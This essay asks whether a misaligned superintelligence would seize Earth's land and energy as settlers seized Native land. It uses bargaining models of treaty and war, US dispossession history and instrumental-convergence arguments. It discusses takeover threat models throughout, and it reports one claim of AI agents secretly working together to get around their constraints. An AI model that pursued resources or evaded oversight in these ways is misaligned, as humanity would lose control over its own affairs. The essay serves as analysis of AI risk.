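# Would a misaligned AI want Earth's resources as settlers wanted land?

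## What does the comparison with settlers claim?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over human affairs without human consent. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend and would not accept. People who worry about takeover are mostly worried about superintelligence, which is AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. In *The Problem*, written on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) say that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals. They expect human extinction if researchers build one with anything like today's methods.

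Goals can go wrong because nobody writes them into the system's code. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville and one of the most pessimistic people in the field, explained this on the interview show Triggernometry (2026). He said companies train a system on all the data they have and then run experiments to find out what it has learned, much as biologists study an unfamiliar animal.

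Saying that such a system "wants" something is shorthand for how it behaves and implies nothing about an inner life. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats it as a common misconception that a misaligned AI must be conscious to be a threat. Developers train AI systems to pursue increasingly complex strategies, and a system that plans well towards some result will behave as if it wanted that result, whether or not it feels anything.

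No AI takeover has happened, so those who warn of one argue partly from precedents, such as the fate of peoples whose land settlers took.

Colonisers wanted different things from the places they colonised. Extractive colonialism keeps the existing population in place to use its labour, taxes or trade. In settler colonialism, the subject of a well-known theory by the historian Patrick Wolfe, newcomers come to stay and replace the existing society on its land. *Conservative AI and social inequality* (2020), following the historian Lorenzo Veracini, describes the settler kind as "organized around dispossession, indigenous elimination, and control over land", and takes Canada as its example. Dispossession here means that the holders of land lose it, whether through force, coerced treaty, fraud or unequal purchase. Real colonies often mixed the two kinds, but the difference matters a good deal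 to the colonised, because a coloniser who taxes them loses income when they die, while a settler who wants their pasture may lose nothing.

(The phrase "AI colonialism" usually refers to something else. *Decolonial AI as Disenclosure* (2024) uses it for the way the development and deployment of AI perpetuates colonial injustices, including the extraction of data and natural resources. In that usage people and companies do the colonising. In the comparison with settlers, the AI does.)

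### Who makes the comparison

The most explicit recent version is James Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* (2026). Miller, an economist who wrote the essay with extensive help from an AI, describes thirteen ways superintelligence could turn out badly and gives historical cases for each. He uses the British in Australia as a case of power asymmetry. The settlers had stronger technology and organisation than the small, dispersed Aboriginal communities. They seized land, reshaped ecosystems, devastated the original population and treated Aboriginal values and institutions as negligible. Miller thinks a superintelligence could have the same kind of power over all of humanity. Human preferences would then stop mattering, "not because the system is hostile" but because humans could no longer enforce them.

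The British half of the analogy is about seizing land and devastating a population. The AI half doesn't mention land. It describes a superintelligence gradually taking control of "key resources and institutions" until human interests become politically irrelevant. A people can be politically irrelevant and still be alive and living at home, so the passage leaves open how far the resemblance is supposed to go.

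Miller's other cases make this harder to settle, because many of them are not settler cases. After 1066 the Normans restructured English landholding, law and church offices so that power ran through their own networks, and they pushed aside the native elite. The European powers in the Scramble for Africa extracted labour as well as resources. The East India Company acquired an army and collected revenue from the Indian territories it came to rule. Those conquerors lived off the people they had conquered and had strong reason to keep most of them working. The collection is good evidence that a small, well-organised force can subdue a large society. It is much weaker evidence about what happens to the society afterwards, because the outcomes differ from case to case.

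Yampolskiy has compared the coming contest between AI and humanity to colonial conquest, "guns against sticks", as quoted in Niko Movich's post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He explained his reasoning on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). People have never managed to make other people safe, he said, since employees steal and spouses cheat. But a group can restrain an individual because all humans have roughly the same power and intelligence. He argued that people could not restrain something a million times smarter in the same way.

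This is an argument about who would win. Asked on Triggernometry why the winner would hurt anyone, Yampolskiy said an AI might cool the whole planet because computers run more efficiently in the cold, or turn the planet into fuel for a journey to another galaxy, and people would die as a side effect. He added that these were hypotheticals "not grounded in anything". He offered them to illustrate an AI with no built-in concern for human safety, not as forecasts.

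In the best-known sentence on the subject, which doesn't mention settlers, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, starts from this line in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which answers people who suppose that an indifferent AI would leave humans alone. He replies that living things contain energy, that an AI could do whatever it was going to do faster or better by consuming that energy, and that indifference gives it no reason to hold back. As in the Australian case, the stronger party bears no grudge, but the weaker party occupies something useful or, here, is made of it.

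### Power, motive and outcome

Put side by side, these versions run together three claims that could be true or false separately.

- **Power:** the stronger side can take what it wants, and the weaker side cannot stop it.
- **Motive:** the stronger side wants the very things the weaker side lives on, which for humans means land, energy and matter on Earth.
- **Outcome:** the stronger side removes the weaker side, and does not keep it for use or leave it in place.

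In Miller's account, all three claims held in British Australia. The Norman conquest fits the claim about power and partly fits the claim about motive, since the Normans wanted land. It does not fit the claim about outcome, because they also wanted people to farm that land. On Triggernometry, Yampolskiy favours a comparison with humans and squirrels. Humans have overwhelming power over squirrels but mostly don't want what squirrels live on.

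Much of the writing on takeover infers what an AI would do from what it could do, without examining its motives. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, objects to this step. He shares the fear of superintelligence, and for the sake of argument he assumes an autonomous one whose goals conflict with humanity's and which regards humans as a threat. Even then, he argues, extermination does not follow, because a mind that capable could negotiate with people, deter them, manipulate them, make itself indispensable, or remove the conflict of interest. This is logically fair, but listing the options does not show which one the AI would choose, and some of them, such as manipulation, would still leave humans without control of their affairs.

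An Effective Altruism Forum post, *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do*, goes further and proposes that conquest is the wrong model. Its central claim is that agents who seek power and have divergent goals overwhelmingly settle into mutualism, avoidance of conflict, or indifference, none of them catastrophic. But this claim concerns agents who are powerful relative to each other. Mutualism needs a partner with something to offer, and avoiding a conflict makes sense when the other side can hurt you. If humanity had no such power, only indifference would remain, and Soares argues that indifference would be fatal.

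Whether misaligned AIs could overpower humanity is a large, separate dispute. If they could not, the questions of motive and outcome would hardly arise, so the claim about power is assumed from here on for the sake of argument. The claims about motive and outcome are the ones to test.

### The reply that AI "has no resource hunger"

Movich attacks the motive claim most directly, in the same post that quotes "guns against sticks". He accepts that the image captures the difference in power but says it misidentifies the source of the danger. In his account, scarce resources and competition for territory sent Europeans overseas, rather than better weapons alone, and the worst harm to Indigenous peoples came from disease, which neither side understood at the time. By contrast, he says, AI "has no resource hunger", does not compete with people for territory, food or survival, produces nothing until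 someone prompts it, and has only the goals people give it.

To support this, Movich also argues that motivation is not automatic even in humans, as depression shows, and that AI has no mechanism for generating it. He adds that consciousness evolved because humans had to predict other humans whose intentions they could not see. One AI can read another's parameters, so in his view AI has no similar pressure to become conscious. He does not conclude that AI is safe, and compares it to antibiotic-resistant bacteria, which people bred by accident through careless use of a powerful tool.

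Parts of Movich's argument fail. Whether an AI is conscious doesn't matter if an unconscious system can pursue a goal. An AI's parameters also aren't transparent in the sense Movich needs. Yampolskiy said on The Great Simplification that a neural network is a huge matrix of numbers, and that finding one cell that responds to faces does not explain how the whole network reaches a decision. The claim that an AI has only its users' goals also looks weaker now. In the same interview, Yampolskiy described thousands of AI agents in OpenAI's systems working together for four months to get around their constraints, without reporting it to the humans in charge. People had set those agents to work, presumably with prompts, but the prompts did not determine what the agents did next.

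The motive claim does not depend on appetite, though Movich is right that software has no hunger. Miller notes that systems built to cure cancer, make paperclips or compute digits of pi would all need computation, energy and physical security. This idea is called instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. If it holds, an AI could seek resources without craving them, as a firm seeks office space.

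The point about disease weakens Yampolskiy's argument less than Movich supposes. In Yampolskiy's frozen planet scenario, mass death is also a by-product, and freezing the planet would kill people as surely as deliberately seizing their land. But the point about disease does suggest that "taking" may be too narrow a word for what an AI might do to the places where people live.

The one serious point left in Movich's reply is about scarcity. If settlers took occupied land because the land they wanted was scarce, then the comparison holds only to the extent that something humans live on would also be scarce for an AI, or at least easier to take than to find elsewhere. Kornetzke makes a similar point. He writes that Earth is a tiny reservoir of matter and energy in a solar system full of asteroids, planets and moons, and asks why a superintelligence that found Earth a problem would stay. Soares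 anticipated this question and answered that an AI does not have to choose, since it could harvest both the sun and the biosphere. Neither argument is complete without estimates of what Earth is worth to an AI and what the AI would lose by leaving it alone.

### Why it matters to someone who already expects takeover

A complete AI takeover could end in several ways for people. Interviewers introduce Yampolskiy as someone who puts the chance of extinction above 99%, yet in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy* he lists several bad outcomes. Everyone might be dead, or people might be safe and alive but deciding nothing, "like animals in a zoo". A milder outcome, which is not on his list, would leave people living much as they do now, in their own towns and countries, with no say over anything that matters. Which outcome follows depends heavily on whether an AI would want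 what people live on.

Commenters on Soares's essay disagreed sharply about how much this difference matters. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who takes the risk of AI takeover seriously, put the chance that a takeover would kill billions nearer to 50% than to 99%. He considered killing purely for resources possible but less likely than several other routes to the same result. Another commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls the distant universe. If the arguments don't support near-certain death, he said, announcing it is misleading, just as it would be misleading for climate activists to say that missing the next emissions target will soon kill everyone.

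Soares did not accept the charge. He said his essay addressed only what a truly indifferent AI would do, and that whether an AI would be indifferent was a separate question. He also acknowledged that he was not arguing with high confidence against humanity getting some small future, perhaps on a spare asteroid or in a zoo kept by aliens. He had not thought much about it, because he mainly cared about the use of the rest of the universe, which humanity would have lost either way. Those priorities are coherent, but most people who ask whether AI will kill them probably don't share them. For them, the difference between extinction and a small future is most of what is at stake.

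Survival on those terms could still be grim. When a Triggernometry host suggested that humans might become well-kept pets, Yampolskiy agreed that this could happen and called it one of the better outcomes, but he pointed out that owners sometimes neuter their pets or have them euthanized.

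## Why did settlers want land, and when did they buy it, seize it or leave it alone?

Settlers who cleared a valley for wheat and cattle could not share it with people who hunted in its forest. They also did not need those people's labour, since they could plough the land themselves or bring in others to do it. The British mostly wanted land to farm, whereas French fur traders depended on Native trappers, who were much better at the work. A trader who drove them off would have had no furs to sell. The legal scholar Eric Kades (2000), in *The Dark Side of Efficiency*, suggests that this difference may explain why the French had more peaceful relations with Native nations in North America than the British did.

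The contrast is rough, since many Native nations farmed on a large scale themselves and the French fought some of them. In 1669 a French traveller reported six square miles of cornfields around each Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) village. Two decades later, the governor of New France claimed to have destroyed over a million bushels of corn in two of these villages.

In *Settler colonialism and the elimination of the native* (*Journal of Genocide Research*, 2006), Patrick Wolfe called territoriality, the settlers' need for the land itself, the "specific, irreducible element" of settler colonialism. Settlers justified what they did by race, religion and the supposed superiority of their civilisation, among other reasons, but Wolfe thought their main motive was access to territory. Native people were therefore an obstacle just by staying at home, even if they attacked no one.

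Wolfe called what followed "elimination". Settlers killed people, but they also drove them out, confined them, and absorbed them into settler society so that no separate people remained with a claim to the land. He thought elimination had sometimes become genocide but that the two should be distinguished.

### Did settlers really have no use for the people?

Wolfe (2013) writes in *The Settler Complex* that new colonists generally tried to get Native people to work for them but soon gave up outside a few industries. It was risky to depend on a population they were also trying to displace. Native people enslaved near home could escape to friends and relatives who knew the country, and many others died of introduced diseases.

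Colonists did not replace local workers because those workers were unable to do the job. Colonists in Fiji dismissed Fijians as useless and brought in South Asian labourers to replace them, while sugar planters in Queensland shipped Fijians to Australia and found them excellent workers. The founder of New Orleans, Jean-Baptiste Le Moyne de Bienville, advised the French crown to exchange local Native people for Africans enslaved in the Caribbean. He reasoned that the Native people could not run away from an island, and that the Africans would be too afraid of the Native people around Louisiana to run away.

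In the American South, white settlers took Native people's land and enslaved Black people's labor. The United States uprooted about 70,000 Choctaws, Creeks, Cherokees, Seminoles and Chickasaws to make room for white settlement and cotton, and slaveholders moved hundreds of thousands of enslaved Black people there to work the soil. Wolfe points out that slaveholders preserved the people they enslaved, "carefully—albeit not kindly", because those people were valuable property. The enslaved population kept growing after slave imports ended in 1808. The Native owners of the land had no such value to the planters. In this case, being useful to a conqueror kept people alive, but in slavery.

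The historian Robin D. G. Kelley, among others, thinks Wolfe separated land from labour too sharply. Kelley argues that settlers in southern Africa took the land and also wanted the people who had lived there to work for them. Wolfe himself lists exceptions, including Spanish mining in the Andes and the Australian cattle industry, which relied on Aboriginal workers. The Australian exception fits poorly with Miller's use of British Australia as an example of a power so great that it could treat the people already there as negligible. Elsewhere the reliance was temporary. *Reflections on the Anthropology of Sovereignty and Settler Colonialism* gives the example of Guyana, where indentured South Asians eventually took over work that Indigenous people had done.

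A second objection is that elimination never succeeded. *A Structure, Not an Event*, which otherwise praises Wolfe's theory, says that Indigenous peoples "exist, resist, and persist". Anyone who uses settler history to predict extinction has to account for the millions of people whose ancestors survived settlement.

Both objections are right about the history, and they refute the idea that settlers never needed Native people and always got rid of them. But they barely weaken the claim about motive, and the point about labour supports a more precise version of it. Colonisers tended to keep people nearby where they needed work that nobody else could do as cheaply, and to push them out where they wanted only the land.

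### Raid or trade

A settler who wants land can buy it, take it or go without. In *Raid or Trade?* (1994), the economists Terry Anderson and Fred McChesney proposed a simple theory of how settlers and Native nations made that choice. The theory starts with two groups that claim the same land. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' summary of the paper, each group first decides whether to press its claim or drop it. If both press, they either fight or make a deal.

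Whether settlers buy land, seize it or leave it alone depends on what they would lose by each choice. Shawn Regan, a researcher at the Property and Environment Research Center, explained in The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* that better weapons make fighting easier for the side that has them, so raids become more likely. Trades are more likely when land rights are clear and neighbouring tribes recognise them, because bargaining is then easier.

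Bargaining avoids the destruction of war, which kills people, ruins crops and takes labour away from farms. Economists call this destruction a deadweight loss because the winner does not gain what the loser loses by it. If both sides can foresee how a war would end, they can agree to something close to that result in advance and divide what the war would have destroyed. Neither side will accept less in a deal than it expects to get by fighting, so the expected outcome of a war sets limits on the price even if the war never happens.

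Suppose a valley is worth 100 to settlers and 60 to the people who live in it. A war over it would cost each side 20, and each would have an even chance of winning. Putting a price on a homeland is a large simplification, and many of the people concerned would have rejected it.

Suppose a valley is worth 100 to settlers and 60 to the people who hold it. If they fight, each side has an even chance of winning the valley and loses 20 whatever the outcome. Settlers would gain 30 on average by fighting and 100 minus the price by buying, so buying is better for them at any price below 70. The holders would be left with 10 on average if they fought, so selling is better for them at any price above 10. Both sides therefore do better with a sale than a fight at any price between 10 and 70.

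Most of that range is below 60, the valley's value to the people who live there. Without the threat of war, they would refuse to sell for less than that. If they sell for 30, both parties sign and nobody fights, but the residents lose half the value of their home. They accept because war would be worse for them. So a peaceful sale in this model is not evidence of free consent.

Now suppose the settlers grow much stronger. They would win 95% of the time, and the war would cost them only 2, while it would still cost the holders 20. Fighting now gains the settlers 93 on average, so they will pay no more than 7 for the valley. The holders would keep it only 5% of the time, which is worth 3 to them on average, so they would do better to give it away than to lose 20 fighting for it. The range of prices both sides would accept has fallen to between 0 and 7, although the valley is worth as much to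 each side as before.

Let p be the settlers' chance of winning a war for the land, c what the war would cost them, and V what the land is worth to them. The most they will pay for the land instead of fighting is (1 − p) × V + c. As p approaches 1 and c approaches 0, that price approaches zero, however valuable the land is.

Settlers who cannot get land at an acceptable price will leave it alone unless their chance of winning a war for it, multiplied by the land's value to them, exceeds the cost of the war.

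| | Even odds, war costs settlers 20 | Settlers win 95%, war costs them 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Settlers' average gain from war over the valley | 30 | 93 |
| Most the settlers would pay | 70 | 7 |
| Least the holders would accept | 10 | 0 |
| Land not worth a war to settlers | worth less than 40 | worth less than about 2 |

A second valley is worth 30 to the settlers and 60 to its holders. At even odds the settlers leave it alone, because they would lose 5 on average by fighting and cannot offer enough to buy it. Once they are strong enough for the right-hand column to apply, the valley is well worth taking.

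### Why was there any fighting?

In both columns of the table, both sides do better with a deal than with a war. Weakness makes the holders poorer but does not by itself lead to a battle, so explaining why battles happened requires adding something else to the model.

One explanation is that people misjudge their chances. Suppose the holders of the first valley still believe the odds are even, but the settlers know that they would win 95% of the time. The holders will not sell for less than 10 and the settlers will not pay more than 7, so they fight. Kades, who accepts much of the model, thinks this over-optimism was common at first but did not last, because one or two colonial victories were usually enough to convince the nations of a region that another war would do them more harm than good. By his count, the New England colonists fought only two wars in their first century, when they acquired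 most of the Native land in the region. The United States took what is now the Midwest after three battles, the first two of which it lost badly.

Anderson and McChesney found that treaties were frequent and battles few from the founding of the United States to about 1830. After that, the balance shifted towards war as the frontier moved west. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, which gives counts by decade, puts the shift slightly later. Treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next thirty years. After the Civil War, the number of battles rose sharply and treaties stopped.

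Anderson and McChesney put much of the blame on the standing army, the permanent professional force that grew out of the Mexican War of the 1840s and the Civil War. Before it existed, settlers generally had to fight for Indian land themselves or call out a local militia. Afterwards they could ask the federal government to send soldiers. In a later book, which Carolina Journal quotes, Anderson and Peter Hill wrote that a standing army "shifted the cost of fighting to others". It also created full-time officers and military bureaucrats, who Anderson says advanced their careers and budgets by fighting (cited in Birzer 2017, *Terry Anderson’s SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)*).

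If taxpayers bear the settlers' war costs in the even contest, fighting gains the settlers 50 instead of 30, so the most they will pay for the valley drops from 70 to 50. The holders would still accept anything above 10, so a deal remains possible. Shifting the costs to taxpayers worsens the holders' terms and makes poor land worth fighting over, but it does not rule out a bargain over good land. An officer who needs a battle to win promotion poses a different problem, because he gains nothing from a bargain.

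The counts of treaties and battles are weaker evidence for this than they look. Treaties stopped partly because Congress barred new ones in an 1871 spending bill, after years in which the House of Representatives had resented paying for treaties that only the Senate could approve. The government went on acquiring land by statute and presidential order, and a count of treaties doesn't include that land.

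The American army was also small for its task. The Hoover Institution puts it at 5,000 soldiers for a million square miles that were home to 200,000 to 300,000 Indians, and the army's total strength fell for a decade after 1867. Candela and Geloso (2021) describe a similar shift from trading towards raiding in Canada, which the American army cannot explain.

Anderson and McChesney's other explanation is that it was harder to bargain over land with the Plains nations. Regan writes that the eastern nations were mostly farmers with clearly defined land, whereas the Plains nations followed the bison and had claims that were harder to define and enforce. This explanation has some merit, since some western nations had no leader who could commit everyone else to a deal. But hunting nations also had boundaries that their neighbours understood and rules about who could use what inside them, so buyers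 may have thought some claims were vaguer than they were.

### What a sale could hide

Kades mainly objects to the choice in the model's title, between raiding and trading. He argues that the United States never had to pick one, and that it mixed bluff, bribery, fraud and threats into its purchases in whatever combination was cheapest. In his numerical illustration, peace creates a gain of ten for the two sides to divide. War leaves the United States with two and the Indians with nothing, so it wastes eight. The peaceful outcomes range from three for the United States and seven for the Indians to nine for the United States and one for the Indians. American negotiators used every tactic they had to get close to the nine-to-one split.

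In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court confirmed that only the government could acquire land from Native nations. Because settlers and land companies could not bid against each other, the government could keep the price near the lowest that a nation would accept.

Settlers could also reduce what the land was worth to its owners. Crops, cattle and cleared woodland displaced the game that nearby nations ate. If this halves the first valley's value to its holders, from 60 to 30, then even with an equal chance of victory they would lose 5 on average by fighting, and would do better to leave without payment. The least they would accept falls from 10 to 0 without any fighting.

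*Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism* (Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, 2020) models this idea formally in four steps. Settlers arrive and choose how much violence to use, which includes threats and disrupting food supplies. The Indigenous nation chooses how much to resist. The settlers then offer a price, and the nation accepts it or goes to war. In the solution, settlers use violence before the offer because it lowers the price. They use less when violence is harder for them to carry out and more when resistance is harder for the nation. They also use more against people with closer ties to their land, who are harder to buy out.

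The paper illustrates these results with historical events but doesn't test them on data. If it is even roughly right, a decade with many treaties and few battles may still have been violent.

### What happened as the settlers grew stronger

In the first years of the United States, a war over Indian land was expensive. Colonists remembered King Philip's War of 1676, which destroyed or damaged more than half the towns in Plymouth Colony and killed one in twelve of its men. In 1783 George Washington advised Congress that an Indian war could win only land, which "can be had by purchase at less expense".

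In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote to David Campbell, a judge in the territory south of the Ohio River, about a few intruders who had settled on Indian land. He said that fighting a war on their behalf would cost the other inhabitants of the United States "a thousand times their value in taxes". He preferred to send soldiers against the intruders, which he thought was more just and cheaper.

That was the left-hand side of the table. Jefferson was thinking about the people who would pay for the fighting as well as those who would get the land, which was the opposite of the arrangement that Anderson and McChesney blame for the later wars.

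Scholars disagree about how much conscience influenced the United States' decision to buy Indian land. Felix Cohen, who founded the study of American Indian law, noted that by the end of the eighteenth century the United States had at least twenty times as many people east of the Mississippi as the Indians did, and enough veterans to form an army. He thought it could have seized the land, and took its continued purchases as a sign of principle. Kades replies that the country still lacked the means to seize it, since northern nations had crushed two American expeditions in 1790 and 1791. He thinks the United States would have been more brutal if brutality had been cheaper.

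Later history supports Kades more than Cohen. If principle had kept the terms fair, they should have stayed fair as the United States grew stronger. The political scientist Arthur Spirling analysed the wording of the treaties, statutes and presidential orders that transferred Indigenous land between 1784 and 1911, including treaties that the Senate rejected. He used principal components analysis, which finds the main ways a set of texts differ, to build an index that runs from conciliatory language to harsh. The language grew harsher over the nineteenth century.

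There is also some evidence about prices, which we can't infer from harsh words alone. In *The elasticity of force*, a master's thesis that Anderson supervised, Wood (1992) concluded that the government used its superior military strength to pay less for Indian land.

Between 1790 and 1871, a Native nation was more likely to lose its land in a given county once settlers had moved into the county next door, even after allowing for settlers in the county itself. Fairly sparse settlement was enough to raise the risk. When more people want a house, an owner with secure property rights can usually ask for more money or decide to stay. Native nations did not gain this bargaining power, because the neighbours who wanted their land also made it easier to take.

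The worked example also treats a deal as final, but American officials reopened many of theirs. By 1900 the land in some counties had been subject to five treaties, statutes or orders. The Senate never ratified the eighteen California treaties of 1851, and the nations that had signed them lost their land without payment. A nation that sold half its territory to secure the rest might therefore face the same buyer again a generation later, with less land and fewer allies.

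### Georgia and Michigan

By the 1830s the United States could have removed almost any Native nation east of the Mississippi by force. How it treated each nation seems to have depended partly on what settlers thought the land was worth.

The Cherokee Nation held productive farmland in Georgia, and a gold discovery made it more valuable. Georgia passed laws to take it. The Cherokee went to the Supreme Court, which ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. But President Andrew Jackson still supported moving eastern nations across the Mississippi, which Congress had funded in the Indian Removal Act of 1830. In 1835 a group of Cherokee who were willing to leave signed a treaty that gave up the land. The nation protested that the group had no right to sign on its behalf. The federal government answered that it could not protect the Cherokee, and the army marched those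 who remained to what is now Oklahoma on the Trail of Tears.

Officials in Michigan also wanted the Native communities there to go west. In 1838 most of these communities refused, telling the government, "We do not wish to go West: we object to it entirely". Only 651 of about 8,000 people left. By 1850 some 6,000 were living in Michigan, on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales with money saved from payments for land they had ceded earlier.

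The Cherokee had objected just as firmly and had a better legal case. The most likely reason for the different result is that fewer settlers wanted land in Michigan, given its soil, resources and climate. The government was almost certain to win in both places, but it had much less to gain in Michigan, and rounding up thousands of people and marching them hundreds of miles still cost money.

Two cases cannot prove this. The communities in Michigan also bought land under American law like any other purchaser, which may have protected them. It is hard to say how much this would have helped them in Georgia. But low demand probably made this defence easier too, by keeping land cheap enough for its former owners to buy back.

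### What was left

The Michigan result was unusual for the country as a whole. In *Effects of land dispossession and forced migration on Indigenous peoples*, Farrell, Burow and colleagues (2021) tried to measure how much land Indigenous peoples lost in total in what is now the contiguous United States. They used treaties, court records, government surveys and Indigenous nations' own archives to find each tribe's earliest documented lands, often those it held before its last forced move in the nineteenth century. They compared these with the lands on which federal or state governments recognise the tribe today.

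Several tribes often used the same area, so the researchers calculated the loss in two ways. If each piece of land counts once, tribal land shrank by 93.9%, from about 7.0 million square kilometres to 0.43 million. What they call coextensive land, which counts a shared area once for every tribe that used it, shrank by 98.9%.

Of the tribes in the historical records, 42.1% have no recognised land today. The others all have less land than they did, holding on average 2.6% of their former area. A few tribes with relatively large reservations pull up that average, and the median is 0.4%.

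These percentages are approximate. For the earlier period, the researchers counted a whole county as a tribe's land if the tribe had territory anywhere in it, but for the present they used precise reservation boundaries. This probably exaggerates the loss. Some tribes and homelands are missing from the historical records, which understates the loss. Neither problem is nearly large enough to change the general picture. The study also measures land rather than people, and many tribal members live outside the recognised areas.

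The land tribes hold today is worse in some ways than their historical land. It has about two more days a year above 38 degrees Celsius, gets nearly a quarter less rain and is 19% less likely to lie over oil and gas. It is also far smaller. But it is lower and less rugged on average, which makes it easier to cultivate, so the comparison for farming is mixed.

Historians have found that governments tended to move tribes to land that settlers considered undesirable. The figures on heat and rain are consistent with this. The figure on oil is harder to interpret, because officials in the 1830s were not considering oil when they chose land, and some of what they chose later proved very valuable. Oklahoma, where the army sent the Cherokee, has so much oil and gas under its tribal areas that Farrell and colleagues repeated their analysis without the state.

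Native people kept land for as long as few settlers wanted it, but settlers could come to want land long after they had decided to leave it alone. When prospectors found minerals in the Dakotas, the United States reduced the Great Sioux reservation it had agreed to by treaty. Under the Dawes Act of 1887, the government divided reservations into individual plots, and tribes lost another 90 million acres, by a much-quoted estimate.

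This sort of protection is discouraging for someone who expects a takeover. Misaligned AIs with the power to overrule humanity would be in the right-hand column of the table or beyond it. If they could take land with almost no effort or loss, they would have little reason to buy it, and by this arithmetic they would leave humans only the land that was worth almost nothing to them. The United States never reached that point. Removing people always took money and soldiers, and sometimes lost votes or troubled consciences, which is partly why some communities could stay where they were.

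The same arithmetic also allows for a better result. If AIs had very little use for the places where people live, even a small drawback to taking those places would be enough to deter them. Michigan's climate gave similar protection to the people who refused to go west, by making their land less attractive to settlers. For this to protect humans, Earth would have to be that unattractive to AIs, and remain so as they found new uses for things.

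## Why would an AI want matter and energy at all?

Settlers needed land to feed themselves and provide for their children, and a growing family needed more each generation. An AI has no body to feed and no children, so it would want farmland, sunlight or iron only if they helped it do something else. The communities in Michigan kept their homes largely because the newcomers had little use for the place. People could hope for the same protection from an AI only if its goals gave it little use for the resources they depend on.

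### Useful for almost anything

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that an AI would want matter and energy almost whatever its purpose. He thought advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve and protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently unless someone deliberately counteracted these tendencies, so even a system with a harmless goal could do harm.

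Omohundro called these tendencies drives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, found the word misleading because it suggests an urge. He noted that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, although most people have good reason to do it if they want their other plans to work out. His instrumental convergence thesis requires only that some means help with many goals in many situations. Bostrom also thought that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake, so a superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

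The settlers differ less from such an AI than they first appear to. A cotton planter in Georgia, too, wanted land only to grow cotton and make money from it.

But people also pile up wealth far beyond their needs, and Bostrom put much of this down to status, mates and influence. He argued that an AI with nobody to impress would still have two reasons to want more than the computers needed to run its own mind. First, advanced technology could turn matter and energy into something useful for almost any goal, such as faster computers, backup copies or defences. Second, an AI that built one spacecraft able to copy itself could get the rest with very little further effort, so even a slight use for more resources would justify going after them.

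Bostrom stated some of the argument's limits. Gathering resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that can't easily collect them or convert them into something it can use. If other agents already hold everything within reach, there may be nothing left to gather.

*Instrumental Convergence*, on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, compares AIs to drivers, who have many destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel. The analogy illustrates well why an AI would want some energy, but it is a poor guide to how much, because drivers stop when the tank is full and an AI might always have a use for more.

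### How much is enough?

Suppose an AI runs a paperclip factory, a stock example in this literature. If its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, its demand for materials has no limit, because another ton of steel always means more paperclips.

Bostrom pointed out that a much smaller goal could have the same effect. Suppose an AI wants exactly 32 paperclips and tries to maximize its chance of success. It bends 32 pieces of wire, and there is a 1% chance that something is wrong with the batch. Each inspection catches nine out of ten of the remaining problems, so the first cuts the chance of failure to 0.1%, the second to 0.01% and the third to 0.001%. The chance of failure never reaches zero, so the AI always gains a little from another inspection, and from another power plant to run more inspections.

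This AI would keep inspecting forever only if inspections had no downside for it, as Bostrom said. Suppose the AI considers each inspection as bad as losing 0.05 percentage points of its chance of success. The first inspection raises that chance by 0.9 points and the second by 0.09, so both are worthwhile. The third would raise it by only 0.009, so the AI stops after two.

It is not obvious why an AI that cares only about 32 paperclips would try to save electricity, unless its developers have somehow made it care about waste. People put down one project because they have others, but an AI with a single goal has nothing else to use the electricity for.

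Other goals do run out:

| The AI's goal | Would more resources help? | Where demand ends |
|---|---|---|
| Make as many paperclips as possible | Always | When there is nothing left to take |
| Make 32, with the highest possible chance of success | Always, but less each time | Where the cost exceeds a tiny gain, if there is a cost |
| Make 32, with at least a 99% chance of success | Only up to 99% | Soon after the wire is bent |
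| Make 32 by Friday, and ignore everything afterwards | Only if they arrive before Friday | Friday |
| Make 32 and change as little else as possible | Only if the benefit outweighs the disturbance | Early, if the AI minds disturbance enough |

The third goal in the table is an example of satisficing, or accepting any result that is good enough. In 1956, the economist Herbert Simon proposed designing agents this way. Satisficing removes the reason to expand but does not forbid expansion. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, warn that one sure way to get a good enough result is to build a second, powerful AI that pursues the goal without limit.

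The Friday deadline rules out slow projects, such as opening a mine, but the AI could still seize any resources within reach before then. An AI that dislikes change will disturb little if it minds only the changes it makes itself, but if it minds all change, it might want control over people, who change things constantly.

A goal that can be completed can also require a great deal of matter and energy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who speculated that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers, might decide to consume the Earth to build supercomputers for the search. The AI would be done once it found a proof, but it is dangerous because it doesn't know how much computing the search will take and has no reason to be sparing.

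According to Bostrom, caring only about one small place would not limit an AI's demand for resources either. An AI that wanted only to keep its home planet in a certain state could still use the resources of other star systems to defend it, or to calculate how best to run it. This seems right if the AI can travel through space using very few resources. Such an AI would also have its own reason to look after its home planet, though people might not like the state it preferred.

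### Stripping a place the AI does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wanted to replace these intuitions with a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, each of which can be in various states. At each step, an agent allocates its resources among the regions. What it can do in a region depends on the resources it has put there, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and chooses the plan with the highest total value.

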